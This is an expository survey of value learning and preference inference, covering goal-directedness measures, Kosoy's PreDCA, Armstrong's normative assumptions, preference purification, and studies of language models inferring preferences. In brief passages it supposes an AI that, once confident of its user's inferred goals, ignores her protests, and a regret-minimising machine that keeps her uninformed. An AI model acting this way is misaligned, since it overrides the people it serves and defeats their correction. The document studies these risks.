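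The choice of variables matters even more. If U can depend on the system's own actions, every policy without randomness has the highest possible MEG, because U can reward whatever the system does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the observer define U over other variables, such as where the system ends up. But this doesn't separate ends from means. They prove that if a system's decisions affect one variable only through a second, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the second as towards the first. For example, if Ann's choice of vehicle affects her boss's mood only through her arrival time, she will seem to care about her arrival time at least as much as about her boss's mood.

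MEG also doesn't distinguish between pursuing a goal and pursuing its opposite. Because the algorithm allows a negative λ, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that reaches it 80 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance, which assumes that systems are better than chance at getting what they want.

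Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that attempts to do so only measure how well a formal model fits a system. They object that in a grid without cheese, a mouse that longs for cheese and one that doesn't both score zero. It is also unclear whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and each answer gives a different utility function U. If two mice compete, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The first objection only partly applies, because MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. The second is harder to answer, because any fixed set of variables already assumes how finely to describe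 the goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two newer approaches. Tom Everitt and colleagues first measure what a system can do in controlled tests, then assess how fully it uses those abilities towards a goal, so that a weak system doesn't look unmotivated. This assumes the system was trying during the tests. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera train a classifier to recognise goal-directed neural networks from their internal activity. They use networks trained on sparse feedback as their examples of goal-directedness, so the classifier's accuracy depends on whether those networks are in fact goal-directed.

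### Doing better than a random policy

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, measures intelligence by how unlikely it is that a random policy would do at least as well. For a system with policy π* and a utility function U,

g(U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)]

where the probability is over policies π drawn from some chosen distribution and U(π) is the expected utility of following π. This resembles Yudkowsky's measure, but it counts policies instead of outcomes, so a single lucky result doesn't make a system look intelligent. The expected utilities also come from a prior over possible worlds, not from the facts. Ann therefore doesn't count as incompetent for believing a radio report that she had good reason to trust.

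Kosoy uses the same quantity to work out what a system wants:

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π) ≥ U(π*)]

A utility function U is likely to be a system's goal if U is simple and the system is unusually good at satisfying it. On a logarithmic scale, U's score is g(U) − K(U), where g(U) measures how unusually good the system is at satisfying U and K(U) measures how complex U is. The highest score across utility functions also indicates how much of an agent the system is.

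*Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) explains the penalty K(U) with a basket from which Alice picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato, in that order. The goal "pick those four in that order" fits her choices perfectly, but "pick red things" is more natural. If the basket holds 20 different items, five of them red, a random picker has a one in 116,280 chance of matching the list and a one in 969 chance of taking four red items. The list therefore scores about 17 bits for fit, but writing it down takes about as many, so the penalty roughly cancels the score. The goal of picking red things scores about 10 bits for fit, so it does better overall if it takes fewer than 10 bits to state.

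### Whether this escapes the impossibility result

According to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behaviour and simplicity can't rule out that Ann wants to be late and reliably chooses what looks worst to her. Kosoy's measure does rule this out, as the following example shows. Suppose there are 20 kinds of morning, and on each, only one of the bus and the tram gets Ann to work on time. That allows 2²⁰ policies, or about a million, which the observer treats as equally likely. Ann takes the punctual vehicle on 18 kinds of morning and the late one on the other two. The complexities in the table are made up but plausible.

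| What Ann might want | Policies that do at least as well | g(U) | K(U) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To be on time | 211 | 12.3 | 5 | 7.3 |
| To be late | All but 21 | 0.0 | 5 | −5.0 |
| Nothing | All | 0.0 | 1 | −1.0 |
| To do exactly what she does, listed morning by morning | 1 | 20.0 | 20 | 0.0 |
| To be on time, except on those two kinds of morning | 1 | 20.0 | 12.6 | 7.4 |

Wanting to be late gets a low score because Ann is so bad at being late. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Kosoy's formula adds the assumption that people are fairly competent at getting what they want. That assumption isn't always true, though most people would accept it. For example, when Ann presses the snooze button on nine mornings out of ten, the formula ranks a wish to sleep above a wish for breakfast, as Boltzmann rationality does.

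The complexity penalty is meant to exclude the trivial goal of doing whatever was done. It excludes the morning-by-morning list but not the last row, which describes the same policy more briefly. Naming two kinds of morning out of 20 takes 7.6 bits, and treating them as part of the goal gains 7.7 bits. The formula therefore can't show whether Ann slipped up on those mornings or wanted to be late.

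If her lapses follow a pattern, the formula favours the wrong answer. Suppose she is late on both kinds of frosty morning because she gives in to the temptation to take the slower vehicle, which has the nearer stop. Suppose also that adding "except in frost" to the goal takes only 3 bits. The goal with the exception then scores 12.0, which makes it about 26 times as likely as plain punctuality. Soto expects the preference for simple utility functions to pick out a person's values without their biases, which Soto considers more complex. That may be true of scattered slips, but many human biases have simple triggers.

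The result also depends on the distribution from which the observer draws the random policies. Kosoy suggests one that favours simple policies. Ann's policy is then less surprising, and the goal of doing whatever she does gains about as many bits as the shortest program for her policy contains. The penalty for describing that goal is about the same, so its score is close to zero. But the same distribution also limits the score of every other goal. Suppose a goal takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a routine that tries every policy and keeps the best takes 100. A program of 1,100 bits then pursues the goal perfectly, and a random draw produces it with a probability of at least about 2^(−1,100). No system can score more than about 1,100 bits for this goal, or 100 after the penalty. The sensible goal can therefore outscore the degenerate one by only about the length of that routine, and a different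 programming language could change a margin of that size. This is essentially the same as Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

The argument does not account for computing time. A routine that tried every policy would be impractically slow, and if only fast programs counted, a capable system could outdo almost all of them. Kosoy wants measured intelligence to depend on computing resources, so a version with time limits might do better. That version would need its own proof.

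### An AI that looks for the people who made it

Kosoy's proposal for using the measure is called PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, in which an AI describes the world from outside and has to find itself in it. The AI would proceed as follows:

1. It works out which programs are running in the world, where "program" includes whatever a brain computes. If a robot moves left when a program outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, then the world would look different if the output changed, so the program is running.
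2. It uses g(U) − K(U) to find which of these programs are agents and what they want.
3. It looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The engineer who switched it on is one. As Soto points out, so is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, and so are any distant aliens who could have invaded.
4. It classifies the precursors to find its user. It might look for the agent whose actions affect it most directly, and use a rough scientific model of humans to set aside cats and aliens.
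5. It infers the user's utility function, or those of a group of users, and acts on it.

The AI serves the wishes the user had before the AI existed, so it gains nothing by changing them. It also has no reward signal to tamper with. Classification also addresses the risk that an AI that favours simple hypotheses will come to believe it lives in a simulation run by a hostile agent. That agent would be one of the AI's precursors, and the AI would discard any hypothesis that contained such an agent.

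For the plan to work, Soto says, the definitions must above all give common-sense answers in messy real situations. The plan must also serve the wishes of people alive now while leaving room for later moral progress, unless locking in their present values would be acceptable.

Kosoy acknowledges several weaknesses. The definition of a precursor may have major holes. For example, if a hypothesis already implies that the engineer will switch the AI on, supposing otherwise contradicts the hypothesis, so the AI may fail to recognise the engineer as a precursor. Kosoy also had no concrete plan for the classifier, which would need knowledge from outside computer science. Once the AI is confident that it knows its user, it will defer to that person only as far as the inferred utility function requires. If it wrongly concluded that Ann doesn't mind being late in frost, her protests might not be enough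 to stop it.

The formula is most likely to go wrong in this way with imperfect agents. Kosoy accepts that their utility functions are somewhat ambiguous, but suspects that the AI could settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by choosing cautiously. An arbitrary choice between the first and last rows of the table would determine whether the AI concludes that Ann minds being late on two kinds of morning, which seems too important to leave to chance. A perfect agent's utility function is ambiguous too, because its policy is still optimal if utility is set to zero after an action it never takes, as noted in the discussion under *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*. By then Kosoy had renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation.

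Kosoy thinks the strongest objection is to the underlying theory, which requires that running more programs never makes a world worse. The destruction of everything is then always the worst possible outcome, so no utility function in the theory can represent the preferences of someone who would rather have no world at all than a world of torture. Kosoy has suggested several ways around this, including that humans don't reason as the theory's ideal agents do, but finds that each has strange consequences.

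## Assumptions that choose among rival explanations of behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an assistant can't work out what Ann wants from behaviour and simplicity alone, so it needs a further assumption. They call an assumption normative if it favours one of two explanations that predict the same behaviour. Suppose the assistant gives even odds to a sensible Ann, who likes quiet trams, and a reversed Ann, who hates them and always picks what looks worst to her. Ann says, "I wish I'd taken the tram." Both explanations predict this sentence, so the odds stay even. If the assistant also assumes that such statements are true 95 per cent of the time, the odds become 19 to 1 in favour of the sensible Ann.

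The assistant could get the same result by favouring the sensible Ann from the start. Either way, no observation supports the assumption, so Armstrong regards it as part of the definition of what Ann wants, not as a way to discover it.

### Stated regret

Armstrong's first proposal is to assume that stated regret is accurate. "Stated regret" means people saying they wish something had gone differently, not the value a policy loses.

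Suppose Ann's employer gives out travel passes by lottery. If Ann gets a tram pass, she says she is pleased, and if she gets a bus pass, she says she wishes she had the other one. Her only choice is what to say. An observer who allows for a planner that always picks the best option and one that always picks the worst has four explanations:

| Pass she wants | What she wants to say | How she chooses | In short |
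| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tram | The truth | Best option | Honest |
| Bus | The opposite of the truth | Best option | A successful liar |
| Tram | The opposite of the truth | Worst option | A failed liar |
| Bus | The truth | Worst option | Tries to be honest and fails |

If stated regret is accurate, Ann wants the tram pass, which rules out the second and fourth rows. It does not rule out the failed liar, who wants the pass and wants to hide that fact, but is so bad at lying that she always tells the truth.

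To rule her out, the observer needs to see Ann try to get a pass. Suppose employees can improve their chances by signing a list for the tram or a list for the bus, and Ann signs the tram list. Since she wants the tram pass, a planner that always picks the worst option would have signed the other list. The observer could still claim that Ann chooses well except when she speaks, but describing that planner takes an extra clause to name the exception. If there are eight kinds of decision, the clause takes 3 bits, which makes this planner eight times less likely under the standard simplicity prior. Simplicity couldn't exclude the reversed Ann, but it can help here because the assumption about regret fixes which pass Ann wants, so the observer can't reverse that preference.

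The assumption fails when people don't mean what they say. If an elderly aunt gives Ann a bus pass for her birthday, Ann will say she is delighted. The assistant then has to identify when regret is genuine, and a full account of that would be long. Without one, it can explain a puzzling remark either as politeness or as a sincere report of an odd preference, and simplicity is again a poor guide to which is right. One commenter imagined a person who regrets every choice, and whose regret therefore reveals nothing about their preferences. Armstrong also warns against building a machine that only minimises regret. Such a machine could prevent regret by keeping Ann from finding out that the trams were running.

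### Answers, emotions and stories

If expressions of regret are informative, other statements should be too. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers defining people's values by what they say about them, after a learning system has filtered out lies and biases. But the system would need to learn from labelled examples of lies, and those labels are also human statements. He thinks such a definition would be useful but would probably fail badly in unusual cases.

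He then asks how people decide that something is a bias. To call a change of behaviour irrational, they need a view about which differences between situations shouldn't matter, and logic alone doesn't provide one. For example, someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch isn't inconsistent, because everyone accepts that the time of day matters.

Suppose Ann sometimes offers 30 euros for a lamp and sometimes 20. In one case, she offers more after hearing a high random number. In a second, she offers more after the seller compliments her than after the seller insults her. The third case is the same as the second, except that the exchange is broadcast to the public. Her offer changes by 10 euros in each case, but Armstrong would call the first change a bias, the third perfectly rational and the second something in between. He attributes these judgements to the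 stories people tell about themselves, in which insults and public reputation are good reasons to want something and random numbers are not. In these stories, people also have a few broad emotions, such as shame and joy, and their small, isolated preferences count as quirks.

Under this normative assumption, the assistant counts something as a preference only if it connects to an emotion or theme in such stories. This rules out a reward function that gives Ann a bonus for paying more after hearing a high number, even though that function fits her behaviour perfectly.

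The proposal can also reject real preferences. Ann may care a lot about having the front seat on the top deck, although it plays no part in any story about her life. The stories can be flattering too. If Ann thinks of herself as a morning person, the assistant will treat her use of the snooze button as a lapse, even if she would really rather sleep. Armstrong admits that the proposal is vague and that different people and cultures would resolve its inconsistencies very differently. He suggests training an AI to recognise the main emotions and stories before letting it interpret people's answers and ask its own questions. He expects this to be more stable than letting the AI find its own categories, but doesn't report a test.

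### The argument from language

Armstrong treats speech as one source of evidence among several. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2024) makes the stronger claim that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment between people and AI systems.

The main argument starts from economics. When a principal delegates a task to an agent, things can go wrong even if both want the same outcome. Suppose Ann thinks of a number, and she and her assistant both win a prize if the assistant guesses it. Their interests match perfectly, but the assistant will usually fail because it doesn't know the number. Conversely, economists have proved in a standard model that a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes even a selfish agent do what the principal wants. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly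 a problem of missing information. More complex information requires a richer means of communication, and only language can express goals to any degree of detail.

LaCroix considers whether inverse reinforcement learning could replace language by inferring what people want from their actions. The objection is that too many reward functions fit any behaviour, and asking people what they want is much faster than watching them. In the example of Ann's boss, watching her commute for years under one timetable couldn't show whether she liked buses or wanted to be punctual, but asking her "Would you still take the bus if your boss didn't mind you being late?" might settle it in a minute.

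This supports the weaker claim that language is very useful, which LaCroix offers as a fallback. The stronger claim is harder to defend, because parents manage to serve the wishes of a baby who can't yet speak. LaCroix accepts that simple signals are enough for simple values, so the argument depends on which values count as simple. The result about contracts also assumes that the principal can reward or punish the agent, which may not be possible with a very capable AI. LaCroix acknowledges that the economic model may not apply to the real world.

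LaCroix claims that language is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. The assistant still has to assume that Ann answers its question sincerely.

In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) tested how much it helps to ask users about their preferences. Their system, CLIPR, has a language model ask the user a few questions, turn the answers into rules such as "always serve drinks cold", and use the rules to interpret vague requests. On three datasets, it chose the action the user preferred 83, 48 and 67 per cent of the time. A system that wrote rules from labelled examples without asking questions scored 75, 36 and 31 per cent. Another system, which asked open-ended questions but didn't turn the answers into rules, scored 64, 34 and 60 per cent, beating the example-based system only on the third dataset. CLIPR also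 received feedback on its decisions and could ask more questions when its accuracy dropped, so its lead isn't due to the first conversation alone.

### Labels inside the mind

In posts including *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes looking at how people think as well as what they do. People build mental models of real and imagined situations and label some actions and outcomes within them as better than others. Armstrong calls a model together with its label a proto-preference. For example, Ann might picture a quiet tram ride and label it good, then picture herself at a tram stop during a strike and label that bad.

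This proposal avoids the impossibility theorem because it uses evidence from inside the mind, as with the two poker programs. If Ann's brain compares a labelled picture of the tram with a labelled picture of the bus, then the explanation that she wants nothing and boards the bus automatically describes her brain incorrectly, even though it predicts her behaviour perfectly. The proposal also needs a normative assumption, that these labels correspond to what she wants.

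A commenter who called this the most promising approach to learning values objected that someone still has to decide which models and labels are Ann's. When she imagines how her boss feels about trams, her brain contains a model of the boss, including the boss's labels. A machine that counted every label it found would attribute the boss's dislikes to Ann. The machine would also need a rule for reflexes. Armstrong doesn't count reflexes as preferences, but he counts people's attitudes towards their own reflexes. That may be sensible, but a brain scan couldn't show it to be right.

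The commenter also pointed out that people's models contain errors. If a machine copies Ann's model of the morning, it copies her error about the strike too. If it uses a better model, it has to work out how her labels apply in that model. Armstrong replies that most labels have clear central cases. Someone who thinks "if a person is drowning and I can easily help, I should" has a strong preference about ordinary drownings and a weaker one about borderline cases. A machine can recognise the central cases even if it would carry out the rescue with technology that the holder of the preference has never imagined.

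The method isn't yet practical. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would say they couldn't find these models now or within ten years, and Armstrong conceded that his appeals to neuroscience were mostly closer to science fiction. He hopes the definition will still help people decide when to distrust other methods, for example when someone has a reason to lie.

### Values that explain other values

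Even if a machine could read some of Ann's preferences correctly, it would need to know many more. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin or seen the cousin react to scorpions, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want one in the bedroom, because the cousin probably wants to stay healthy. A music service can predict tastes by comparing millions of listeners, but there is no such data for an outcome that has never happened, such as a new kind of catastrophe.

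The assumption here is that people value many things because of what they expect those things to lead to. The total value of an outcome o is then

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

where r(o) is the value of o in itself, the sum runs over the outcomes x that o affects, and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. (De Font-Reaulx writes the terms of the sum in a longer but equivalent form.)

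Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccination would lower her risk of flu from 20 to 5 per cent. She values having flu at −10, staying well at 0, and the vaccination itself at −0.5 because it would make her arm sore. The vaccination's total value to her is then −0.5 + 10 × 0.15, or 1. If she were already immune, it would be −0.5.

A machine can also work backwards from Miriam's behaviour to her preferences. If it sees her get vaccinated, and knows her beliefs and how much she minds a sore arm, it can infer that flu is at least 0.5/0.15, or 3.3, units worse for her than staying well. It can then predict that she would value anything else that protects her from flu. De Font-Reaulx objects that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would probably conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. A machine that made this mistake might offer her vaccinations she doesn't need.

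The assumption makes some strange explanations less plausible, such as that Ann wants to do whatever she does on each particular morning. But it can't exclude the reversed explanation. If every r(o) changes sign, every V(o) does too, so the values of a Miriam who wants flu and always picks the worst option fit together just as well. The machine therefore needs another assumption, such as that her stated regret is accurate, to fix the direction of at least some of her values.

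The inference also requires the right beliefs and reasons. Miriam may not mind flu and may have been vaccinated because the hospital where she works requires it. When a value rests on a false belief, the formula describes what the person wants but not what a machine should do. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they wrongly believe it is harmless, and leaves the question open.

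### Whether language models already share these assumptions

Nobody needs to write out the assumptions people share if a machine can learn them from human text. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) argue in *From Weights to Words* that language models have learned these assumptions. For example, people assume that a student who chose Brown University over Penn State was probably drawn by the small classes rather than by Brown's earlier place in the alphabet. A standard statistical model of choice doesn't include this assumption, but a language model asked to explain the choice gives sensible reasons.

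Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then grouped the reasons into ten themes, such as privacy or emotional depth. They modelled each person's preferences using only these themes. In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, making 20 choices each. Among the roughly 150 people in each experiment who saw none of the themes, the models predicted choices left out of the fitting better than models that used ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. But ten dimensions found by a standard statistical method, without any reasons, predicted film choices about as well as the themes did. The language model's knowledge of human reasons clearly improved predictions only for the dilemmas.

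Other participants could also confirm or delete the model's guesses about their tastes. This improved predictions for dilemmas by a further 4.5 points. It didn't improve predictions for films, where people still strongly preferred the descriptions of themselves that included their corrections. This is a reason to be cautious about any method that assumes people describe themselves accurately.

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that language models interpret choices as people do. The study used 47 descriptions of someone choosing between bundles of sweets. Taking one sweet instead of two others, for example, suggests a stronger liking for it than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular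 sweet, and its ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's. When the bundles contained electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

The same model did badly when it had to keep track of what someone knew. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a person who walks past a Chinese and a Mexican restaurant towards a Japanese one, finds it closed and goes back to the Chinese one. The person evidently likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. When asked directly, GPT-4o gave this explanation a probability of 1.2 per cent. The probability was 48.4 per cent when the researchers had GPT-4o estimate how likely each move was under each of 20 explanations, then combined the estimates themselves using Bayes' rule. GPT-4o's estimates apparently contained much of the information needed, but the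 model didn't combine it without help.

Language models can learn to combine such evidence. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models that recommended one of three flights to simulated users with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. After each round, the user revealed the right choice. Between the first round and the fifth, an ideal Bayesian reasoner improved from 58 to 81 per cent correct on new flights. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 45 to 51 per cent, and human participants from 39 to 47. Gemma 2, a small model, stayed at 37 per cent, barely better than guessing. Training it on the users' true choices raised its final score to 61 per cent, and training it on the ideal reasoner's guesses, including the wrong ones, raised it to 76.

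*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the two trained versions of Gemma 2. The version trained on guesses matched the ideal reasoner's recommendation 84 per cent of the time, and the one trained on true choices 69 per cent. Activity in the models' middle layers partly revealed what each had inferred about the user, and the version trained on true choices had inferred more than it used in its recommendations. *BayesBench* (2026) reports a similar gap in tests with film ratings, where models could infer what type of viewer someone was but didn't reliably use this to predict the person's other ratings.

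The simulated travellers always choose the flight that suits them best, and the ideal reasoner's inferences rely on this. A model trained to imitate that reasoner therefore learns to treat choices as free of mistakes. From Ann pressing snooze, it would presumably infer that she wants to sleep.

Newer models are better at finding unstated preferences, at least when the behaviour is tidy. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 290 household preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it, and the paper's 2026 version tests recent models. A model is shown three demonstrations by a simulated user, then given a vague instruction in a new scene, and must name the preference that applies. The main tests cover rules about where things go and how to handle them, and rules about the order of tasks.

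| Model and evidence | Placement and handling | Order of tasks | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, written record of actions | 92% | 78% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5, no demonstrations | 82% | 19% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 63% | 52% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no demonstrations | 32% | 14% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 could guess most placement and handling rules without seeing the user do anything, so in those cases it relied mainly on what people usually want. It needed the demonstrations to learn the order in which someone likes to do things. Models planned better when they had to write down the preference first. For placement and handling, GPT-5.5's plans were on average 6.1 edits away from the correct one when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 2.4 when it first stated the preference it had inferred, and 0.1 when the researchers told it the true preference.

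The correct answer in this benchmark is the rule the simulated user follows. A model can therefore score well by finding a pattern in the demonstrations, without judging whether a real person would want that pattern, follow it out of habit or regret it.

### Inferring preferences and predicting choices

A model can interpret choices as people do and still be poor at predicting them. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When it reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payout. People's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48, and with GPT-4o's predictions at 0.61. Psychologists have found that people also overestimate how rational others are. GPT-4o seems to have learned this mistaken assumption from human text, so its agreement with people about the sweets doesn't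 show that either is right.

The opposite approach is to train a model on choices themselves. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this in 2025 with Centaur, a language model they trained further on records of many psychology experiments to predict what participants do next. Such a model can predict choices without separating preferences from mistakes. If Ann presses the snooze button nine mornings out of ten, the best prediction is a 90 per cent chance that she will press it tomorrow, whether she wants to sleep or wants breakfast and gives in to temptation. Even if Centaur predicted her perfectly in every situation, it would have learned only her policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows from the start.

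## Which inferred preferences should guide action

Even if an assistant worked out exactly why Ann acts as she does, it would still have to decide which of her preferences to serve. She rides the crowded bus because she prefers it given what she believes about the strike, and she presses the snooze button because at that moment she prefers to sleep. Both preferences explain her behaviour, but she might not want an assistant to act on either. Her normative preferences are the ones that should guide action on her behalf, and researchers disagree about how to find them and whether everyone has them.

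False beliefs are the easiest case. Ann's preference for the bus depends on her mistake about the strike, but her preference for a quiet, punctual trip doesn't, so the assistant can keep the second and work out the first again with the right facts. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe how Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin do this with bets. Their method infers people's beliefs from the bets they accept, compares those beliefs with the real frequencies, and calculates what each person would have chosen with accurate beliefs. It would give wrong results for anyone who values money more on strike days, because of the problem with state-dependent utility.

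Addiction is harder, because a smoker may know all the facts. But a smoker who keeps trying to quit rejects the habit most of the time when not smoking, which gives an observer some reason to favour the wish to stop. Infante and colleagues are sceptical of models that split a person into a rational part and an impulsive part, but they allow that such a model is perhaps reasonable for addiction.

The hardest cases are those where people's choices depend on something irrelevant and nobody, including the chooser, can say which choice was right.

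### Prices that follow an irrelevant number

Armstrong and Mindermann's social security number example comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), in which Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about 70 dollars. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Either answer could become binding, so the students had a reason to be honest. The table gives the average maximum price for four of the products.

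| Students, by last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest numbers would pay more than three times as much for the keyboard as those with the lowest. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

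In a second experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant 30-second sound and then said how much they would need to be paid to hear more of it, so they knew what they were pricing. The researchers had first asked some of them whether they would repeat it for 50 cents, and others whether they would for 10 cents. The 50-cent group wanted an average of about 60 cents, compared with about 40 cents for the 10-cent group.

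Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often start with only a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would pay between 5 and 30 dollars for an average wine and arbitrarily agrees to pay 25. They then treat that answer as a precedent, so they must value a rare wine at more than 25 dollars and keep later answers consistent with earlier ones. This person could pass every test of revealed preference just by remembering past choices, without having had a preference before making them.

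Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) found that early experiments gave strong and consistent results and later ones gave weaker and less consistent results. But Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that one widely noticed failure to replicate the effect produced results entirely consistent with the original.

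The problem also arises without social security numbers. In a 1990 experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money treated the mug as worth $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money. It seems irrational for the wording to matter so much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

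### Purifying preferences

Many economists respond by treating the inconsistency as a mistake and trying to recover what the person would have chosen without it. Hausman calls this preference purification. He defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, a ranking of alternatives that takes into account everything the person thinks bears on their value. A preference is therefore a judgement that can be wrong. Hausman regards people's preferences as good evidence of what would make them better off when they are thinking of their own interests, know the facts and judge without distortion, but he doesn't equate satisfying preferences with making someone better off. The distortions he lists include inertia, short-sightedness, weakness of will and addiction. When these affect preferences, he recommends purifying the preferences before relying on them.

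In one version of the method, described by Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's earlier answers to questions about hypothetical risks. The doctor fits a model to those answers in which people misjudge probabilities and give losses extra weight. The doctor then resets those two features to the values an unbiased person would have, keeps the rest and chooses accordingly. An AI assistant would be following the same plan if it inferred Ann's biases and preferences together, as Evans and colleagues do, and then acted only on the preferences.

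Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid any claim about what the person really wants. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect a planner's evaluation. The order of the options is an example, and so is a number the person has just heard. Then, roughly,

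x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available

and x is better for the person than y only when P* holds.

Suppose Ann would pay up to 16 dollars for a keyboard after hearing a low number and up to 56 after hearing a high one. According to P*, buying it for 10 dollars is better for her than not buying it, and at 60 dollars not buying is better. At 40 dollars her choice depends on which number she heard, so P* doesn't rank the two options. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, P* never forms a cycle, and that no other criterion ranks more pairs of options without ever overruling a choice.

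This caution leaves options unranked in many of the cases where an assistant would want guidance. Ann chooses breakfast when she sets her alarm but sleep when it rings. If the time of choosing is an ancillary condition, neither option counts as better. An economist can rank them by excluding one of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel note that some would exclude the later choice, because temptation influenced it, and others the earlier one, because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. They add that choices alone can't settle which one to exclude.

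They also need a rule for what counts as ancillary, and they suggest asking whether a condition would change if a planner made the choice instead. A car's colour would stay the same, so it counts as part of the car. The time at which Ann chooses is ancillary, because she would no longer be the one choosing. But this rule also sets aside Ann's dislike of having her assistant pick her bus, a kind of preference Sen thought economists overlooked.

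### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Purifying Ann's preferences would mean working out what the agent inside wants. They know of no psychological theory in which such an agent exists.

They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with unlimited attention, memory, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the cake would please him and how much the fruit would benefit his health, but the rules of reasoning may not determine how to weigh one against the other. If they don't, and he feels the same pull as Joe towards whatever is in front, he makes no error by following it. His choices can then depend on the display too,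 so a cafeteria manager who wants to know what Joe would choose without mistakes gets no single answer. If rationality required a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner could invent one, but it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along.

Their objection to the doctor's method is more direct. Its users treat the patient as having misjudged the probabilities. But researchers tell the people who answer such questions what the probabilities are, and anyone who has just read that a chance is 1 per cent will say so if asked. So these people don't hold the false belief that their choices suggest.

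The argument still allows some corrections. If several companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, Infante and colleagues call it a mistake to pay more for the same amount. They also accept that the doctor may need consistent numbers to make a decision. In that case they recommend calling the procedure regularisation, which means simplifying untidy data to fit a useful model, and not claiming that it reveals what the patient truly wanted.

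Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions these criticisms. His main example, which Beck (2022) recounts in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, is a person who cares about their health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each one. Hausman thinks we can conclude that this person would prefer fruit if fully rational, without supposing that there is a second agent inside them.

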